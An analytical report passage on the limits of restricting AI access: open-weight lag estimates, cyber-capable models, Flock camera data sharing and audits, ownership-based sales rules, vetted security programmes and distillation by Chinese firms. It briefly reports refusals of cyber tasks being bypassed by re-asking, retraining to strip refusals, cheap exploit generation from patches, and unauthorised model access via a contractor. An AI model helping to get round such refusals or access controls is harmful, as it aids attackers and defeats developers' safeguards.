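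A rival can also publish a model with similar abilities, even if the first developer restricts access to its own. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits by itself, and limited access to trusted defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in making a competitor's release look dangerous. But the two models also score fairly close together on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, with 160 points for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview.

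Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights and gave safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese developer had publicly done this before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and looks up when a publicly available closed model first scored as high:

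lag today = today's date − date when a closed model first reached that score.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights were released. This lag grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates the lag in cybersecurity using Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of several tests. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (162, April 2026). The estimate dates from October, six to seven months after those two models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

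AISI runs its own cybersecurity tests and compares the release dates of models that perform similarly. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

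| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader | 93 days |
| General ability, Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the American leader | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity, Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out in November, about five months after the closed model.

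It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed there, perhaps partly through distillation. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

The headline figures may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without making a model more useful. Raschka also points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. A customer with early access to such a model would have a longer lead than the public figures suggest.

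### How much time a restriction buys

If a developer reserves a general ability for chosen customers, the lag is a rough guide to how long everyone else must wait for a substitute they can run themselves. One example is the ability to find software flaws. Uren (2026) argued in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot. He was right that such abilities would spread, but the delay was still useful. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

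Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining known flaws every h days. After a lag of L days, the share still unrepaired is

2^(−L/h).

If h is 60 days, about 34% of the flaws remain after 93 days and 11% after 195 days. If h is 180 days, 70% and 47% remain. These repair rates are invented, but they show that a restriction adds little safety if defenders are slow to fix flaws while it lasts.

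Slow repairs have also become more dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these fixes in the source code but had not yet sent them to users.

The lag is a much weaker guide to capabilities that depend on private data. The indices measure skills that any developer can train for, not whether a model understands one intelligence service's reports. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a model close to Claude in general ability but none of the classified material an agency may have used for fine-tuning. ChatBIT's developers, for example, could download Llama but had to supply the military dialogues themselves. A restriction on a model tuned with secret data could therefore last for years if neither the data nor the model leaks.

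Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead in some areas by training directly on their users' feedback, which the publisher of a downloadable model doesn't automatically receive.

Private data doesn't protect every feature of a custom model. For example, others can easily imitate Claude Gov's lower refusal rate by retraining an open-weight model, and even retraining may be unnecessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the testers just asked again a few times. Reserving a low refusal rate for one customer therefore hardly delays its spread once a capable open-weight model is available.

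### The case for openness

Open release lets researchers study a model without the developer's permission. They can examine its internal workings, test it for as long as they like and publish criticism without the risk of losing access. If the model is fully open, they can also check its training data. Some of AISI's safety research requires access to model weights.

Open release also makes customers less dependent on a few vendors. Several companies can host the same open-weight model and compete on price, or a customer can run it privately without sending data to the developer. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models it most resembled. Lower prices help criminals as well as hospitals and other legitimate users, who are far more numerous.

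A vendor cannot cut off a customer that holds its own copy of a model. This matters to foreign governments wary of relying on the US government, and to companies that have built their work around a particular version. But the vendor also cannot cut off a police force that uses the model to track journalists.

Users of open models still need suitable chips, and they depend on the publisher for better models. If a country's companies rely on Chinese open-weight models and Beijing stops their publication, those companies would be left with ageing copies. By Raschka's measure, switching to the best American alternative would currently set them back by about three months.

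Developers can keep many of the benefits of open release while reducing the risk by hosting a model first and publishing its weights later. While they host the model, they can see how people misuse it, and defenders have time to prepare. The wait has to be long enough for developers to act on what they learn, because they can't fix the copies people download once the weights are published.

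## Borrowed access and copying from a model's outputs

Someone can benefit from a capability without getting the product or the model weights. An authorised customer can run a search for an outsider, or a company can buy access from a reseller that never asks who owns the company. A rival can train its own model on answers from the developer's model. In these cases the developer still runs the system and could refuse the request, but it first has to find out who will use the result.

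### How police forces search each other's cameras

Flock Safety, an American surveillance company, operates cameras that photograph passing cars, read their number plates and record the time and place. It had more than 120,000 of them in August 2026, according to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026). Police can search these records by plate, or by details such as a car's colour or bumper stickers.

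Each police force has its own network of cameras and chooses who else may search it. According to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report from the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights, a force can admit named agencies one at a time, every agency in its state or within a certain distance, or agencies across the country. An officer elsewhere enters a plate and a reason, and the software searches every network open to that officer's agency. The cameras' owners can later read a log of who searched, when and for what stated reason. The log doesn't show whether the search found the car or whom the officer told.

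ICE, the federal immigration agency, had no contract with Flock, but it could ask a local officer to search on its behalf. In May 2025 the technology news site 404 Media examined the log of the police department in Danville, Illinois. Its article, *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, counted more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had made, some as informal favours, for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose.

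In 2023, Illinois banned the sharing of license plate data for immigration enforcement. In June 2025, the state announced that police had searched one Chicago suburb's cameras 262 times for immigration-related reasons in about three and a half months, according to WJBC's *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says*. Two months later, Capitol News Illinois reported that the Illinois secretary of state had alleged that Flock, the camera company, had itself given border officers access through a pilot programme. Flock paused its pilots with two federal agencies, according to an Associated Press story quoted in Miller's *Giannoulias* (2025).

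UWCHR found both kinds of access in Washington State. At least eight police forces shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol in 2025. The Border Patrol also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that hadn't explicitly agreed to this. Flock may have given it access, or the departments may have turned on nationwide sharing without realising what it covered. The police in Renton, near Seattle, had a list of 91 organisations that shared cameras with them, but their officers' searches reached as many as 6,511 networks. A customer can hardly enforce a restriction if its settings don't show who has access.

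Only three of the agencies with complete records showed no immigration-related searches by outsiders. UWCHR suggests that these three had given access only to agencies from Washington State. Its appendix doesn't fully support this, because it lists out-of-state organisations and a federal one with access to Kittitas County, one of the three. Kittitas County's records covered a single month.

### New laws and product changes

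Flock began to restrict sharing in California, where state law forbids police to give plate data to federal or out-of-state agencies. Flock Safety (2026) listed the changes in an email to police there. It switched off nationwide searches of Californian cameras in March 2025 and blocked new sharing with agencies outside the state that June. In July it added a filter that rejects searches whose stated reason contains certain words, and in December it made officers choose a type of offence from a list.

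These changes came too late to save some contracts. In Mountain View, California, the police had not noticed that a statewide search setting was on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras. Other Californian agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year, according to a City of Berkeley document (2026). The police chief shut the cameras down in February 2026, and the council ended the contract that month.

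The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), adopted in March, is one of the more detailed laws. It bans the use of plate readers for immigration enforcement and allows direct access only to authorised state and local agencies. Vendors must switch off sharing with anyone else by default, and they can't change the system without the agency's knowledge or consent. Agencies must record every search, including its purpose and case number, keep the records for two years, and audit them annually. They must also record each time someone exports or shares data, which would fill part of the gap in Flock's logs. Deliberate misuse is a crime, and victims can sue.

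Other states have relied more on the police to check themselves. Lartey (2026), in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*, reports that Missouri's governor ordered monthly audits and a 30-day limit on most records in autumn 2026. New York banned formal and informal cooperation with ICE from 25 August. But S.T.O.P. (2026), a privacy group that found New York police had searched Flock on ICE's behalf, says the state can hold officers accountable only for searches it can see.

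In August 2026, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, announced that several optional safeguards, described in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026), would become mandatory for police by the end of the year.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What someone still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on which agencies can connect | Direct searches by other agencies | Whether a permitted user is acting for an outsider |
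| Filters by type of offence | Searches for a purpose the camera owner has excluded | Whether the stated purpose is true |
| Case codes | Searches with no case attached, except in emergencies | Whether the case is the real reason |
| Automatic flags and lockouts | Further searches by an account that behaves abnormally | Whether the flagged searches were improper |

### Whether the audits worked

San Francisco's experience suggests that limits on who can connect blocked much of the access they were meant to block. *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026) cites the San Francisco Standard's figure that agencies outside California had searched the city's plate data 1.6 million times in 2024 and 2025. A police audit in May 2026 found 299 improper searches over about a year. The two numbers aren't directly comparable,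 because the outside agencies ran the 1.6 million searches themselves, while a Californian intelligence centre that was allowed to search ran the 299 on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies.

The police cut off the centre's access. Flock told KTVU, a local television station, that the logs had let the police find the problem and that "this is how accountability is designed to work". That is partly right, but some of the searches were about a year old by then. The police chief also said he didn't know which searches had found a car or what the centre had passed on, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026).

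The 299 searches made up 0.005% of the total, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*, which implies about 6 million searches in all. That rate is reassuring only if the audit caught most of the misuse. The ACLU raises the same issue with Flock's tool for flagging abnormal searches, which it says might catch 95% of offenders or 5%, since nobody independent has tested it. If the San Francisco audit's detection rate were somewhere in that range, the actual number of improper searches would be between about 315 and nearly 6,000.

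Audits catch some people. In August 2026 police in Savannah, Georgia, dismissed six employees accused of misusing the cameras, for instance by searching for friends and family. The department had learned of the alleged misuse through Flock's audit function, according to *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026). By then more than a third of Flock's customers had voluntarily adopted its tool for flagging abnormal searches, and Langley linked the tool to several arrests of officers. But the forces that volunteered may be the most willing to act on a warning.

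Many of these searches are legal outside the states that ban them. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* describes 38 immigration searches that Florida's wildlife police made in January 2026, each across more than 5,000 networks, which appeared in the log of a university in Indiana. Nearly 800 of these officers have immigration powers under an agreement with ICE, which has signed such agreements in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). Flock says it blocks immigration searches where state law forbids them and lets its customers decide elsewhere. It also says in *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) that ICE has no direct access. Even if that is true, police in another state can still search for a driver in Indiana on ICE's behalf.

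ICE can also get information from the cameras without asking anyone to search. Many police forces have Flock compare passing cars with lists of wanted plates from the FBI. Only ICE adds plates to one of these lists, called "Immigration Violator". The digital rights group EFF found that police in Sparks, Nevada, had switched this list on, although their website listed immigration enforcement as a prohibited use. The alerts go to the local police, who can decide whether to tell ICE. An audit of searches would not reveal this, because the alerts don't require a search.

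Flock's supporters point to crimes solved and missing people found, and Flock says its cameras helped locate more than 1,000 missing people in July 2026. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued over the cameras, thinks the safeguards miss the main problem, which is that police decide for themselves when to search. He wants police to need a warrant from a judge. Officers would then have to justify a search to someone outside the police before making it, which neither case codes nor audits require. Getting a warrant would slow urgent searches, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies.

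A developer of hosted AI would face the same difficulty if an approved intelligence analyst asked a model to summarise intercepted messages and then emailed the summary to a police officer. The developer could confirm that the analyst's account was genuine and perhaps read the request, but it would have no record of the email.

### Resold accounts and ownership limits

A developer can also try to exclude a class of customers, which means every seller has to recognise them. Anthropic doesn't serve customers in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In September 2025, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* that companies from these countries were still using its models, for instance through subsidiaries elsewhere. It therefore began to refuse any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a region it doesn't serve. According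 to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and it also applies to customers who don't buy directly from Anthropic.

A billing address gives a seller at least a rough idea of where a customer is, but it doesn't show who owns the customer. Indirect ownership is especially hard to check. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Malaysia. Multiplying the shares gives

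0.6 × 0.6 = 36%,

which is below the limit. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the software firm, so a seller that follows control up the chain would refuse the sale. Two honest resellers could reach opposite answers unless the developer tells them which method to use.

Resellers also earn money from each sale and pay for each check. A company that one reseller turns away only needs to find another that is less careful.

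A rule on nationality would be even harder to apply, because a company that passes an ownership check may employ people from dozens of countries who all use the same software. Some companies may not know which models they use. After the American export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and code systems that called either model.

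Anthropic says it has the ownership rule because a government such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or help its intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries operate. This is a serious concern, but the 50% threshold is crude. It excludes a harmless game studio with a Chinese parent and admits a firm whose largest shareholder is a Chinese company with 49%. A rule based on the actual risk would be fairer but much harder for a reseller to apply.

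### Stronger models for vetted security teams

Developers check customers more closely when they offer models with fewer limits on cybersecurity work. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need more permissive models apply separately. In April OpenAI gave some vetted members GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses less security work. OpenAI warned that it might limit access through other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose.

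Before Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified public sector teams, it chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. Through the project, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Choosing members by hand produces a short list of organisations that have a lot to lose. It also favours large companies, though volunteers who maintain widely used programs may need the help more. OpenAI's approach reaches more of these volunteers, but a dishonest security researcher can also pass an identity check.

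Members of these programmes can't lend out their accounts, but they have to share some of what the model finds, because a flaw stays open until the software's maintainers hear about it. A useful report often explains how to trigger the flaw. Anthropic also asked its Glasswing partners to share lessons with one another as far as they could. The programmes therefore restrict access to the model much more tightly than they restrict its results. Once a member has sent a report, the model's developer has to trust the people who receive it.

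Anyone who gets into a member's account also gets the member's permissions. According to Greenberg Traurig, Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted, so the vetting replaces much of the protection that those safeguards provide with ordinary users.

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission, through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors. The group reportedly wanted to try out the model and didn't use it for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. Keeping the model limited to a few dozen organisations therefore depended on the security of Anthropic's contractors.

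### What distillation copies

The Decoder's account of Anthropic's ownership rule mentions another worry, that companies could use Claude to speed up their own AI development through distillation. In its simplest form, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and collects the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give similar ones. If x is a prompt and y is the teacher's answer, the training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

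−log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to that answer. The value falls towards zero as the teacher's answer becomes more likely. After enough examples, the student also answers new prompts more as the teacher would.

Early evidence suggested that models trained on another model's outputs mostly learned to imitate its style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but targeted tests showed little or no improvement on tasks that the collected answers didn't cover well.

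Distillation works better when the teacher shows its reasoning. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model in two ways. The model solved 47% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition after learning by trial and error, and 72.6% after learning from about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions by DeepSeek's larger R1 model. DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full reasoning. Developers of many closed models hide the reasoning or show only a summary, so outsiders get less from those models.

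The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, training data or filters, and it learns little about subjects its developer didn't ask the teacher about. The developer also decides which answers to keep, so the student needn't learn the teacher's refusals, and a restriction that depends on them may not carry over. But an outsider who can query only the public Claude can't distil what a custom model such as Claude Gov learned from its own training.

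### The accusations against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

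The officials are right about the technique, as developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but this doesn't answer the complaint about breaking a supplier's terms. Some critics object to that complaint coming from companies that trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. But a customer that accepted a contract is in a different position from one that never signed anything, however the American models were made.

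Anthropic had published more detailed accusations in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within a day. Anthropic could recognise the pattern and close accounts, but by then it had supplied millions of answers.

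An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Anthropic's figures show why both views can seem reasonable. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. If each contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, the total would be 6.8 billion. Moonshot says it used 15.5 trillion tokens in the initial training of its Kimi K2 model, so the exchanges would equal about

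6.8 billion ÷ 15.5 trillion ≈ 0.04%

of that. Claude's answers could not have replaced this stage, which needs huge amounts of text, many chips and skilled engineers. But 3.4 million exchanges are about four times the number of examples that made such a difference to DeepSeek's smaller model. Distillation could therefore account for much of a model's skill at particular tasks, such as writing code, and still be a small part of what it took to build the model.

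We would expect a lag of a few months whether rivals were copying or were capable but had fewer chips, so the size of the gap can't show which explanation is right. A better test would be whether the gap widens after American developers make distillation harder, which they can do by limiting how much each account uses, verifying more customers and showing less of a model's reasoning. Each of these measures also burdens honest customers, who may need high volumes or want to check how the model reached its answer.
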